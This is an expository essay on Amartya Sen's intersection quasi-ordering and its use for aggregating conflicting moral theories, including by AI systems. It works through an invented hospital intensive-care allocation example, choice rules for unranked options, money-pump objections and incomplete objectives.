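# Sen's intersection quasi-ordering as a way to aggregate moral theories for AI

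## Sen's method and the problem it was made for

The intersection quasi-ordering ranks options by several standards of value when nobody knows exactly how much weight each standard deserves. One option ranks at least as high as another only if it does so under every reasonable set of weights. If some reasonable weights favor one option and others favor the other, the two stay unranked. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen devised the method in 1970 for welfare economics, to add up the welfare of different people when it can be compared only roughly. A human or AI decision-maker who takes several conflicting moral theories seriously can use the same method, as can an AI system with several objectives and no agreed way to trade them off.

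A quasi-ordering is a ranking that is reflexive, meaning that every option ranks at least as high as itself, and transitive, meaning that if x ranks at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x ranks at least as high as z. It may leave some pairs of options unranked.

### Comparing welfare: all or nothing

To claim that a policy raises total welfare, an economist must weigh one person's gain against another's loss in the same units. Suppose a policy raises Anna's welfare by 3 points on her scale and lowers Ben's by 2 points on his. The total rises by 1. But if nothing ties Ben's scale to Anna's, we could double all of Ben's numbers and still represent his welfare equally well, much as we can give a temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Ben then loses 4 points, and the total falls by 1.

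*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) gives the general condition for adding welfare across people. Replacing a person's welfare numbers u with α + βu, where β is positive, loses no information about that person taken alone. Sums across people are meaningful only if β is the same for everyone, a requirement economists call unit comparability. The constant α can differ from person to person because it cancels when one looks at gains and losses instead of levels.

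In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), Sen noted that the literature on comparing people's welfare had focused on two extreme positions. Alfred Marshall had treated welfare as fully comparable between people, while Lionel Robbins had treated it as not comparable at all. Robbins's view prevailed in the 1940s, and Kenneth Arrow followed it in his impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings into a social ranking while also respecting unanimity, making no one a dictator, and ranking each pair of social states by looking only at how people rank that pair.

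Measuring how strongly each person prefers one state to another does not remove the difficulty. Roberts explains that, on a scale with no fixed unit, strength of preference can be expressed only as a ratio between two differences. Such a ratio involves at least three states, and Arrow's last condition allows only information about the two being compared. Comparable units do remove the difficulty. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only differences in welfare can be compared between people, the rules that meet Arrow's conditions are the weighted sums of welfare.

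Sen argued that people plainly can compare one person's welfare with another's, up to a point. In his favourite example, the burning of Rome, Sen (1999) remarks in his Nobel lecture that nobody has much difficulty in accepting that the Emperor Nero gained less from the fire than all the other Romans together lost. This judgement requires some comparison of welfare between people, but not an exact conversion between Nero's welfare and anyone else's. Sen calls this position between no comparability and full comparability "partial comparability", and defines it precisely.

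### The construction

Let Wᵢ(x) be the welfare of person i in social state x. Let w be a list of positive weights, one for each person, that converts everyone's welfare into a common unit. Some weightings are unreasonable, such as one on which Nero's pleasure outweighs the ruin of a city. The weightings that nobody has ruled out in this way make up the admissible set. (How to draw its boundary is a question of its own.) State x then ranks at least as high as state y if and only if

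Σ wᵢ(Wᵢ(x) − Wᵢ(y)) ≥ 0 for every w in the admissible set.

If x ranks at least as high as y but y does not rank at least as high as x, x is strictly better. If the sum is positive on some admissible weightings and negative on others, x and y are unranked.

An invented example shows how little precision this can take. Suppose the fire gives Nero 10 points on his own scale and costs each of 1,000 other Romans 1 point on theirs. The fire raises the weighted total only if Nero's weight is more than 100 times the other Romans' average. Anyone who is sure that no person's unit is worth more than ten times another's can therefore condemn the fire without knowing the exact weights. If Nero instead gets his 10 points by taking 1 point from each of just 20 Romans, the theft raises the total when his weight is more than twice their average and lowers it when his weight is less. A range from one-tenth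 to ten includes values on both sides of two, so the theft and the status quo are unranked.

The ranking is transitive because each weighting gives a transitive ranking. If the weighted sums for x against y and for y against z are both at least zero, then so is the sum for x against z, because it equals the other two added together. This holds at every admissible weighting, so it also holds for the ranking they jointly produce. Majority voting, by contrast, can produce cycles in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x.

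At one extreme, the admissible set contains every list of positive weights. If even one person does worse in x than in y, some weighting gives that person enough weight to make the sum negative, so x does not rank at least as high as y. The result is the Pareto ordering, in which x ranks above y only if x is worse for no one and better for at least one person. Even the fire and its prevention are unranked, because Nero does better with the fire. At the other extreme, the set contains a single weighting. Every pair of states then has just one sum, and the result is a complete utilitarian ranking.

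Between the extremes, ruling out more weightings preserves any comparison that held at all of them, and may rank pairs that were previously unranked. If x was strictly better at every weighting, it remains strictly better. But if some weightings gave a tie, a strict ranking can become a tie when only those weightings remain. Suppose x gives Anna 2 points more than y and gives Ben 1 point less, with Anna's weight fixed at 1 and Ben's anywhere from 1 to 2. The weighted sum of these differences ranges from 1 down to 0, so x is ranked strictly better. If Ben's weight turns out to be exactly 2, x and y tie.

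Sen published the formal theory the same year in his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. Chapter 7 introduces partial comparability in prose, and its starred, mathematical companion is titled "Aggregation Quasi-Orderings". The word "intersection" appears to come from his work on inequality. The third chapter of *On Economic Inequality* (1973) covers incomplete rankings of income distributions, in which one distribution counts as more unequal than another only if several different measures of inequality agree. In set theory, a ranking is a set of ordered pairs. Each admissible weighting yields one such set, and the intersection is the set of pairs they all share.

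Every quasi-ordering is the intersection of some family of complete orderings, by a general theorem, so Sen's version is distinctive in the family it uses. That family consists of orderings by weighted sums, with weights that someone has judged reasonable. All the ethical content that the method adds to the welfare figures comes from that judgement.

The technical literature that followed is small. Sen (1972) published a one-page correction to his article. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, restates the model as a weighted sum whose weights are an unknown point in a convex cone, so any blend or rescaling of admissible weightings is also admissible. Allowing blends removes no rankings, because a sum that is at least zero at two weightings is at least zero at every mixture of them. Pivato credits Ben Fine, Kaushik Basu and Charles Blackorby with elaborating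 the approach. Blackorby's *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (1975) concerns a second kind of inexactness, in how finely one can measure differences on a single person's scale.

Pivato names Bezembinder and van Acker among the critics, citing their *Factual versus representational utilities and their interdimensional comparisons* (1987). The contrast in their title points to a difficulty. A conversion rate between two people can be right or wrong if welfare numbers measure some quantity in their lives, but if the numbers only encode an order of preference, it is less clear what a range of "reasonable" rates would represent.

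Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) derived a related incomplete ranking from axioms. They dropped the usual demand for completeness and kept continuity, separability, a strong form of the Pareto principle, and the principle that favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. These axioms yield a set of evaluation functions instead of a single one. In their motivating cases, such as climate policy and pandemic response, people disagree about how much inequality matters, so the method need not be limited to doubt about units.

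### Choosing without a best option

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) denies that a ranking meant to guide choice is seriously defective if gaps leave it with no best option. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option, and maximal if no available option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but if x and y are the only available options and neither is ranked against the other, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

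Sen's example is Ashraf, a committed opponent of terrorism in West Asia. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, killing no one, and also to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent one of these but not both. After thinking it through, he does not conclude that either saving Nineveh or saving the thousand is at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that losing Nineveh would be better than losing the whole of Syria. If his options include worse ones like that, he has good reason to reject them and take either of the two maximal options. Which of the two he should take, and whether any further rule should govern that choice, is a separate problem.

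Being unranked differs from being tied. If Ashraf judged the two courses exactly equal, the chance to save a thousand and one people instead of a thousand would make saving them the better course. If the two courses were unranked, one more person saved might not be enough to rank them. Sen's formula gives the same result. In a tie, the weighted sum is zero at every admissible weighting, so the slightest improvement to one option makes it the better one. In an unranked pair, the sum is clearly positive at one weighting and clearly negative at another, so a slight improvement changes neither sign.

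A critic may reply that one of the courses must be better, or the two equal, and that Ashraf has just failed to find out which. Sen answers that this assumption needs its own argument. Under Ashraf's ranking, it is false that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, and the reverse is false too, so no question about the pair is left open. A complete ranking would be convenient for making decisions, but that is no evidence that one exists. This seems right, though it shows only that real gaps are possible, not that Ashraf has found one.

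Sen allows for both diagnoses. Incompleteness is assertive when the gap is the conclusion of the reasoning and no further thought would close it. It is tentative when more information or reflection might close the gap, but the decision has to come first. In the old story, Buridan's ass starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. The gap in its ranking was tentative, since one stack was very likely larger. The ass should have eaten from either, because both were better than starving.

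Roberts draws a similar distinction for welfare comparisons, between finer information that would be meaningless and finer information that is meaningful but unavailable. The formula is the same in both cases, but the admissible set should be treated differently. If there is a correct weighting that nobody knows yet, the set should shrink as people learn more, and any strict ranking that holds at every weighting in the set can be acted on now. This is safe only if the set contains the correct weighting, since excluding it can produce strict rankings that are wrong.

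### Theories in the place of persons

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, rather than about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20. She knows that it would buy either a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In their framework, she has some credence in each of several moral theories, and her options have a choiceworthiness under each theory, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Their default advice is to maximise the credence-weighted average of choiceworthiness. That average faces the problem that Anna and Ben raised, because there is no obvious way to determine how many units of choiceworthiness under one theory equal one unit under another.

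MacAskill's 2016 article "Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem" drew the analogy with social choice, and the third chapter of the book develops it, treating theories as voters. The book also classifies decisions by which comparisons the theories allow, using the categories that Sen and his successors applied to persons: full comparability, unit comparability, level comparability, and incomparability. MacAskill and colleagues present these as the main situations, not as a complete list. They include no separate category for units that are comparable within limits, the intermediate case that Sen developed between the positions of Marshall and Robbins.

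Little published work applies Sen's own construction to moral theories, and the application below is neither his own view nor that of MacAskill and colleagues. The choiceworthiness of x according to theory i replaces the welfare of person i in his formula, and the missing exchange rate between theories replaces the missing comparison of welfare. One option then ranks at least as high as another if it does so at every exchange rate that is not unreasonable. In one counterpart to the Nero example, one theory counts a white lie as a minor wrong, and another counts letting a thousand people die as a very grave one. Someone with substantial credence in both can tell a lie that saves the thousand without settling on one exchange rate between lies and deaths.

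A difference in kind, such as that between duties and quantities of happiness, does not by itself prevent options from being ranked. Sen makes a similar point about goods, noting that a person who loves bananas and hates apples can choose a banana without a common unit for measuring fruit. Options are unranked when reasoning cannot put one above the other.

The analogy between people and theories is looser when it comes to weights. Treating people alike is a reason to give them equal weight once their units match, and Roberts notes that this requirement reduces the weighted sums to the plain utilitarian total. This reason doesn't carry over to theories, since one may be far more probable than another. A theory's weight therefore has to combine the credence it deserves with the rate that converts its units.

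Rough comparisons may also be harder to make between theories than between persons. For persons, Sen cites Donald Davidson's argument that nobody could understand other people's minds at all without some comparison with their own. It is not clear what would provide a similar basis for comparing theories. If nothing does, the admissible range will be wide and more options will go unranked.

Finally, the formula needs differences in choiceworthiness, which not every theory defines. MacAskill and colleagues allow for theories that only rank options from first to last, and for theories that themselves leave some pairs of options unranked. Assigning numbers to either kind of theory would add information that the theory does not contain, and no range of exchange rates can fix that.

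## Building the ranking step by step

To build an intersection quasi-ordering, one lists the options, scores each option under each theory, sets the admissible weightings, compares every pair of options under those weightings, and identifies the maximal options. In an invented example, a hospital has too little intensive care for everyone who needs it, and an AI system advises on how to allocate it. The hospital's ethics committee has credence 0.6 in theory 1, on which only total benefit matters, and credence 0.4 in theory 2, on which patients should get what they have a fair claim to.

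### Scores and pairs

The committee considers four plans. Plan A puts care wherever it does the most good, plan B allocates it by the strength of patients' claims, plan C is a compromise, and plan D is an older, less effective version of A. The value of a plan is 0.6u₁ + 0.4su₂, where u₁ and u₂ are its scores under the two theories and s is the exchange rate that converts theory 2's units into theory 1's. The committee has ruled out rates below 0.5 and above 2.

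| Plan | Theory 1 (total benefit) | Theory 2 (fair claims) | Value | Value at s = 0.5 | Value at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4s | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3.6 + 2.4s | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Only differences between scores count, so a score of 0 does not mean that a plan is worthless. The limits on s hold only for the scales in the table. If someone doubled all of theory 2's scores, the committee would have to halve both limits.

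The difference between the two values in each pair changes linearly with s. If it is at least zero at both ends of the range, it is at least zero everywhere in between, so each pair needs only two calculations, one at each end.

| Difference | At s = 0.5 | At s = 2 | Changes sign at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 4.6 | −1.4 | 1.65 | unranked |
| A − C | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.25 | unranked |
| A − D | 2.4 | 2.4 | never | A above D |
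| C − B | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.25 | C above B |
| C − D | 0.6 | 4.2 | 0.25 | C above D |
| B − D | −2.2 | 3.8 | 1.05 | unranked |

The Pareto ordering ranks only one of the six pairs, A above D, because in every other pair each plan does better under one of the theories. The intersection quasi-ordering ranks three pairs. B and D each rank below some other plan, which leaves A and C as the maximal options. Neither is optimal, and choosing between them requires a further rule. The result also depends on which plans are considered. Without C, the maximal options would be A and B.

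The plans have to be compared under the same weighting. Comparing their ranges of values is a shortcut that can give the wrong answer. B's values run from 2 to 8 and C's from 4.8 to 8.4, so the ranges overlap and the pair looks unranked, but B reaches 8 only at the rate that gives C 8.4.

The other shortcut, collecting the plans that come first at some rate, can miss a maximal plan. Suppose a fifth plan, E, scores 8 under theory 1 and 3 under theory 2. Its value is 5.4 at the low rate and 7.2 at the high one. E never comes first, because A beats it at every rate up to 1.5 and C beats it at every rate above 1. But E is still maximal, because it beats C at the low rate and A at the high rate, so no single plan is at least as good as E at every rate.

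The nearest published counterpart to this procedure is in Jennifer Rose Carr's *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2021), which discusses theories that, like the two here, are precise in themselves but only imprecisely comparable with each other. One of the decision rules she lists for such cases is "intersection maximization", which she credits to a 2004 article by Sen. It permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected choiceworthiness on every admissible way of comparing the theories. This differs from choosing a maximal option only when there are ties. If the committee allowed s to go up to exactly 2.25, C would tie with B at that value and beat it at every other admissible value. B would then not be maximal, but Carr's rule would still permit it.

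### More than two theories

A third theory adds a second exchange rate. If the two rates can vary independently, the admissible pairs form a rectangle, and the difference between two plans is smallest at one of its four corners. With n theories and independent ranges, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ corners to test.

In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (2012), Foster, McGillivray and Seth prove the general result for any set of weightings with flat sides. Every weighting in such a set is a weighted average of the set's corners, so if x does at least as well as y at each corner, it does at least as well throughout the set. They study indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, but they show that Sen's partial comparability has the same structure once the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

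Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, work out the corners for three weights that add up to one. If each weight must lie between 1/6 and 1/2, the corners are the six ways of assigning 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the three dimensions. People who cannot agree on numbers may still agree on an order of importance, which also defines a set with corners. If each weight must be at least as large as the one before it, the same limits leave four corners, one of which is equal weights. Limits that different people set separately can contradict each other. For example, three minimum weights of 0.4 add up to more than one, so no weighting satisfies them.

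### What the range stands for and who sets it

So far the committee has doubted only the exchange rate. It might also doubt its credences, and the test treats the two doubts alike, because the sign of a difference depends only on the ratio between the two theories' weights. That ratio is 0.4s to 0.6, and a higher credence in theory 2 raises it just as a higher s does. Suppose the committee admits any credence in theory 2 from 0.3 to 0.5. At a credence of 0.5 and a rate of 2, B has a value of 10 and C only 9. C then no longer ranks above B, and B becomes maximal along with A and C. (The four combinations of extreme credence and extreme rate are enough to test, since the difference is linear in either one when the other is held still.)

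Recording the credence and exchange-rate ranges separately is still useful because different arguments bear on them. Reasons to believe a theory affect its credence, while the exchange rate depends on which moral differences count as equally large in the two theories.

Credences may also shift with context. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) describe a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade, that can save either an unconscious patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so they lower the credence in utilitarianism for the insulin option and leave it unchanged for the patient. They prove that when each action has its own credences, a broad class of methods can rank one action below another that is worse under every theory. In the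 intensive care example, the committee might cut theory 1's credence from 0.6 to 0.3 for plan A alone because the forecasts for that plan are doubtful. A's value would fall to 3.3, below D's 4.2, although A is at least as good as D under both theories.

Szabo and Modgil regard this as a relative of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. They don't consider it necessarily a flaw. It is a reason, when using the intersection method, to keep the weights the same for every plan and to account for unreliable forecasts in the scores, for instance by giving A a range of scores under theory 1.

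Where might limits such as 0.5 and 2 come from? Philosophers have proposed several ways to fix an exchange rate, which Carr surveys. Jacob Ross suggests finding two outcomes that are not a point of contention between the theories and using the difference between them as a common unit. If that difference is 3 points under theory 1 and 2 points under theory 2, s is 1.5. Ted Lockhart suggests lining up the best and worst available scores under each theory. Theory 1's scores run from 0 to 11 and theory 2's from 0 to 10, so s is 1.1. (This rate depends on the menu. Without plan A, theory 1's scores would run only from 0 to 7, and s would be 0.7.)

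A ranks above C at a rate of 1.1 and below it at 1.5. Carr notes that all such proposals face objections, some significant. If the committee finds both methods defensible and neither decisive, it has grounds to admit both rates and every rate between them.

In an earlier article, Carr tried to avoid comparing theories by spreading credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option is. A reply, *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, argues that this approach still requires value comparisons that someone has to justify. If so, the committee would still need reasons for its rates after switching to Carr's model.

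Carr objects to admitting every rate that nobody can rule out. She argues that the admissible comparisons should represent how the theories actually compare, while credences represent the decision-maker's ignorance, so widening the set to cover ignorance counts the same doubt twice. This matters because one extra way of comparing two theories can turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. Her objection seems right where people can put probabilities on the possible rates, because they can then average over the rates and need no range. It has less force where nobody has defensible probabilities, because the credences then don't represent that doubt.

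Seth and McGillivray assume that people can agree on a minimum and a maximum weight for each dimension even when they can't agree on exact weights. They would exclude weightings that put everything on one dimension, since an index with several dimensions is supposed to reflect more than one of them. By the same reasoning, a committee with real credence in both moral theories shouldn't admit a rate so extreme that one theory decides every case. This rules out the most extreme rates, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should be 2 or 3.

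Choosing a numerical threshold for aggregation is a moral choice. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make this argument about aggregation procedures in general. Their example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. They mark three considerations as favourable, unfavourable or neutral for each option. Removing the post gets one favourable mark and keeping it gets two. If an option needs two favourable marks to be permissible, the system may only keep the post. If a single unfavourable mark is enough for a veto, the same marks mean that the system may neither keep nor remove it.

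Baum and Slavkovik argue that a vote or survey doesn't avoid the choice, because someone must still decide who takes part, how to represent their views and which procedure to use. They conclude that designers should disclose and justify these decisions and leave them open to challenge and revision. For the hospital, that would mean publishing the limits on s, the reasons for them and the names of the people who set them.

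Axioms can narrow the choice of method, but they don't determine how wide a range of weightings to use. Foster and colleagues study rankings that place one option at least as high as another exactly when every weighting in some closed, convex set does. They show that a ranking has this form if and only if it meets four conditions: it is a quasi-ordering, it respects improvement on every dimension, it stays the same when one mixes both options with a third in equal proportion, and it contains no sudden jumps. Any such set of weightings, narrow or wide, produces a ranking that meets these conditions.

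The family of welfare criteria that Miyagishima and Yoshida derive from axioms leaves a similar choice open. Each criterion adds up one term per person, which rises with that person's welfare, but by less and less as the person becomes better off. The criteria differ in how quickly the increases shrink. The transfer principle among the axioms makes sense for patients but not obviously for theories, since it is unclear why we should lower a plan's high score under one theory to raise its low score under another. The family is therefore more useful inside theory 2. If the committee agrees that worse-off patients have stronger claims but not on how much stronger, each criterion it finds reasonable gives every plan a slightly different fairness score.

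### Theories without exact scores

Other theories don't assign scores. Suppose theory 2 ranks B first, C second, and A and D tied for last, with no information about the size of the gaps. The scores 10, 6 and 0 fit this ranking, but so do 10, 9.99 and 0, or 1,000, 1 and 0.

Carr proposes to represent such a theory by a set of choiceworthiness functions and to attribute to it only what all of them agree on. She calls this imprecise choiceworthiness. The functions differ because the theory has no exact score, not because we don't know what it is. Similarly, the best answer to a question about Chile's latitude is a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south, because no single figure is correct.

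A theory that only ranks its options corresponds to the set of all functions that preserve the order. In the example, this removes most of the results. The fairness gap between B and C may be so large that B wins, and the gap between C and D so small that D wins. The only ranking left is A above D, because theory 2 ranks them equally and theory 1 ranks A higher. Narrowing the range of s doesn't help, even if the committee settles on a single rate. Carr reaches the same conclusion in general terms. With purely ordinal theories, the usable rules are "extraordinarily permissive" and prohibit only weakly dominated options, meaning those that are worse than some alternative on at least one theory and better on none.

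Carr doubts that many credible theories are purely ordinal. She imagines a choice between giving $5,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A purely ordinal theory could rank these correctly, but it could not represent the fact that the second is slightly worse than the first and the third far worse than both. She finds this absurd, and suspects that many theories that look ordinal contain rough information about the size of the differences between options.

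Rough information is often enough to restore some of the ranking. Suppose theory 2 scores B at 10, A and D at 0, and C somewhere between 5 and 8. C still ranks above D, because even with the lowest score and the lowest rate, C's value is 4.6 and D's is 4.2. C no longer ranks above B, because if C's score is 5 and the rate is 2, C's value is 7.6 and B's is 8. This leaves two ranked pairs, one more than with a purely ordinal theory and one fewer than with exact scores.

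The same method works for theories that leave some pairs of options unranked. If theory 2 doesn't rank B against C, C's fairness score might range from 8 to 12 while B's stays at 10. C then ranks above B overall, because its lead under theory 1 is larger than any deficit it could have under theory 2.

The problem is harder when both theories are imprecise, because someone has to decide which function for one theory goes with which function for the other. Carr gives an example with two equally probable theories, each represented by two functions. One way of pairing the functions gives act A an expected choiceworthiness of 4.5 or 0 and act B 1 or 2, so neither act is better throughout. If the pairing is switched, A gets 2.5 or 2 and B gets 1.5 both times, so A is better in both cases. Neither theory seems to provide a reason to choose one pairing over the other.

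Admitting every possible pairing avoids an arbitrary choice, but it loses information when theories share some of their content. If theories 1 and 2 both value pain relief, but imprecisely, then a pairing that makes it very valuable in one theory and nearly worthless in the other makes no sense. Carr accepts that only some pairings may be legitimate. The committee should use the same value for any shared component and let the rest vary.

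### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Exact scores make it easy to see what different limits on s do to the result.

| Range of s | Pairs ranked (of 6) | Maximal plans |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | 5 | A |
| 1.3 to 2 | 5 | C |
| 0.5 to 2 | 3 | A, C |
| 0.2 to 5 | 1 | A, B, C |

With a range from 0.2 to 5, the result is identical to the Pareto ordering, so the committee would have learned as much by setting no limits. This is a sign that the range is too wide. Sometimes nobody can defend a narrower one, and then the committee should report the long list of maximal plans. But if it set wide limits merely to avoid an argument, it should reconsider whether it takes a rate of 5 seriously.

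When the range of weights is wide, the share of pairs that can still be ranked depends on the options. Foster and colleagues compared 177 countries on the Human Development Index for 2004 and found that 69.7% of all pairs keep their order under every possible set of weights. Among the top ten countries, only four of 45 pairs do. Moral choices that reach an ethics committee probably resemble the top ten more than the full list, because people tend to reject plans that are bad under every theory before that stage.

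A range that is too narrow is harder to notice, because the system still gives a clear recommendation. With s between 1.3 and 2, it ranks five of the six pairs and recommends C. With s between 0.5 and 1.2, it also ranks five but recommends A. Both ranges exclude 1.25, the rate at which A and C tie, so whoever set the limits has chosen between total benefit and fair claims, perhaps without knowing it. A warning sign is that a small change to one limit removes the winner's lead. At a rate of 1.3, C beats A by only 0.12, and lowering the limit to 1.2 leaves the two unranked.

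A small lead at one weighting can still survive any change of weights. Australia led Sweden on the index by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same amount. Foster and colleagues found that no change of weights could reverse Australia's lead, but Ireland's could reverse once the weights moved more than 14.3% of the way from equality towards counting health alone. The rates at which pairs change sign give the same information for the four plans.

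Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studies how quickly the admissible rankings diverge as the set of weights grows, and the committee can do something similar by hand. If it starts from a rate of 1 and widens the range by equal factors in both directions, it can no longer rank B and D just past a factor of 1.05, A and C past 1.25, A and B past 1.65, C and B past 2.25, and C and D past 4. The committee should settle its limits before it sees this list, because a member who knows that C needs a rate above 1.25 can easily find reasons why 1.3 is the lowest reasonable rate.

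## What to do when options are left unranked

If we admit exchange rates from 0.5 to 2, plans A and C are both maximal and neither is optimal, but the hospital has to run one of them. An AI system that advises the hospital or acts for it needs a further rule to choose between them.

### Maximal plans that are never best

Sen gives the most permissive answer in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), which is that a decision-maker may choose any maximal option. Ashraf, for example, may save either Nineveh or the thousand people. If the list of options is finite and the ranking is transitive, at least one option is maximal, so the rule always permits a choice.

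The philosopher Isaac Levi set a stricter test in *Hard Choices* (1986). An option passes only if it is best under at least one admissible weighting. The two rules can give different results when there are three or more options, but with two options they differ only in some cases involving ties.

Suppose a planner proposes plan F, which scores 9 under theory 1 (total benefit) and 2 under theory 2 (fair claims). The value of F is 5.4 + 0.8s.

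| Plan | Scores | Value at s = 0.5 | Value at s = 1.25 | Value at s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| C | 6, 6 | 4.8 | 6.6 | 8.4 |
| F | 9, 2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 |

Plan F is maximal but never best, like plan E, which scored 8 and 3. A beats F at every rate below 1.5, and C beats it at every rate above 1.125, though at a rate of 1.25 F comes within 0.2 of both. The hospital may use F under Sen's rule but not under Levi's. One more point for fairness would change the result under Levi's rule, because a plan scoring 9 and 3 comes first at every rate between 1 and 1.5.

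Levi's rule looks better if the hospital can draw lots. A lottery with a 62% chance of A and a 38% chance of C has an average score of 9.1 under theory 1 and 2.28 under theory 2, which beats F on both. In general, suppose the admissible set of weightings is closed and includes all blends of its members, and each theory values a lottery at its average score. Then if an option is beaten at every weighting, even by different options at different weightings, a single lottery beats it at all of them. So when lotteries are allowed, F is no longer maximal, and the two rules again differ only over ties.

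The dispute then depends on whether the theories value a lottery at the average of its outcomes. Theory 2 might rate it lower because it settles patients' claims by chance, or higher because it gives each claim some chance of being met. After the draw, the hospital has either A or C, and neither ranks above F. F also has some appeal as a compromise that involves no gamble, since its value is never more than 1.4 below that of the best plan, while A and C can each fall 1.8 short. A hospital that cannot draw lots, or whose theories count against doing so, has a reason to keep F on the list. Otherwise it's hard to see why anyone would pick F over the lottery.

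### Trading down in two steps

Both rules apply to one choice at a time, and a series of permitted choices can end badly. Suppose the hospital is running A and gets an offer to switch to C. The two are unranked, so it may accept. Later it gets an offer to switch from C to A⁻, a worse version of A that scores 10 and 0. A⁻ is worth 6.0 at every rate, while C is worth 4.8 at the low rate and 8.4 at the high one, so these are unranked too. If the hospital accepts again, it ends with a plan worth 0.6 less than the one it started with, whatever the true rate. Philosophers call this a money pump, because a trader could collect the loss as a fee. Levi's rule permits both switches, since each plan is best at some rate in both pairs.

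Johan Gustafsson uses cases like this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to argue that rational preferences have no gaps. His argument is weaker than the one against cyclic preferences. An agent that prefers C to A, A⁻ to C and A to A⁻ has a reason to make every trade, whereas the hospital is merely allowed to make its two. But an AI system that makes thousands of choices and picks at random among maximal options will sooner or later make both trades.

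The standard reply is to add a rule against taking any option that is worse than one already turned down. After giving up A, the hospital must refuse A⁻, but it can still keep C or go back to A. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen develops a formal choice rule designed to keep agents with gaps in their preferences from ending up with dominated outcomes. An agent that knows all the offers in advance can get the same protection by comparing whole sequences. "Switch twice" is worse than "never switch" at every rate, so the agent rules out switching twice at the start and sticks to one of the other sequences.

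This protection requires a reliable record of what the agent has turned down, which an AI system that starts each session afresh will lack unless someone keeps one for it. Oddly, it also makes what an agent may choose now depend on what it chose before. Two hospitals may both be running C and rank all plans identically, but if only one of them gave up A to get there, that hospital may not accept A⁻, while the other may. Gustafsson rejects this dependence on the past, on the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen.

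His principle is somewhat persuasive when chance removes an option. Suppose a staff shortage makes C impossible and leaves the hospital with A⁻ and B, which are unranked because B's value runs from 2 to 8. Under the rule, the hospital must adopt B because it once turned down A, even though adopting B doesn't bring A back. An exception for cases where the replacement has been lost would fix this but make the rule more complicated. On balance, the reply still seems good enough, because it shows that an agent can have gaps in its ranking without being exploitable, as long as it doesn't treat each choice as if it were the first.

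Another remedy is to let each choice narrow the set of admissible rates. Switching from A to C makes sense only at rates of 1.25 or more, and switching from C to A⁻ only at rates of 1 or less, so no single rate supports both trades. If the hospital drops all rates below 1.25 when it chooses C, C ranks above A⁻ from then on. But every such choice removes more rates, so after enough of them the ranking is close to complete, and this may be due to a few early choices that nobody had much reason to make.

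### Objectives with gaps

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have objectives that rank all outcomes from best to worst. He based this on proofs in population ethics that certain attractive principles cannot all be true.

A simplified version of Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox shows how this happens. World 1 contains a small, very happy population. In world 2, those people are even happier, and there are also a great many others whose lives are barely worth living. World 3 has as many people as world 2, all equally well off, at a level slightly above the added group's. It seems that world 2 is at least as good as world 1, that world 3 is at least as good as world 2 because it removes the inequality, and that world 1 is better than world 3. These judgements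 form a cycle.

Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles must be left uncertain, however long the cycle. Suppose only the comparison between worlds 1 and 3 is left open. If world 2 is at least as good as world 1, and world 3 at least as good as world 2, then by transitivity world 3 is at least as good as world 1, so the pair is ranked after all. The intersection method can leave only two principles uncertain. For example, if one complete ordering rejects only the judgement about worlds 1 and 2, and another rejects only the judgement about worlds 2 and 3, they agree that world 1 is better than world 3 and disagree about the other two pairs.

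Eckersley lists several ways a system could respond when options are left unranked: do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random, search harder for a clearly better action, or treat the options as equally good. Very capable agents might also do research to break the deadlock. He considers none of these responses ideal.

In the hospital example, doing nothing means keeping the current plan. If that is D, doing nothing is the only response the committee can reject, because A and C both rank above D. Treating A and C as equally good is harmless if it only means that either will do, but it is a mistake to believe they have equal value when they are merely unranked. A search should look for a plan whose value at least matches that of A and C at every admissible rate. A plan scoring 10 and 3 would meet this condition and be optimal, even though A does better on benefit and C on fairness.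 A system that can generate new plans should probably try this before asking anyone for help.

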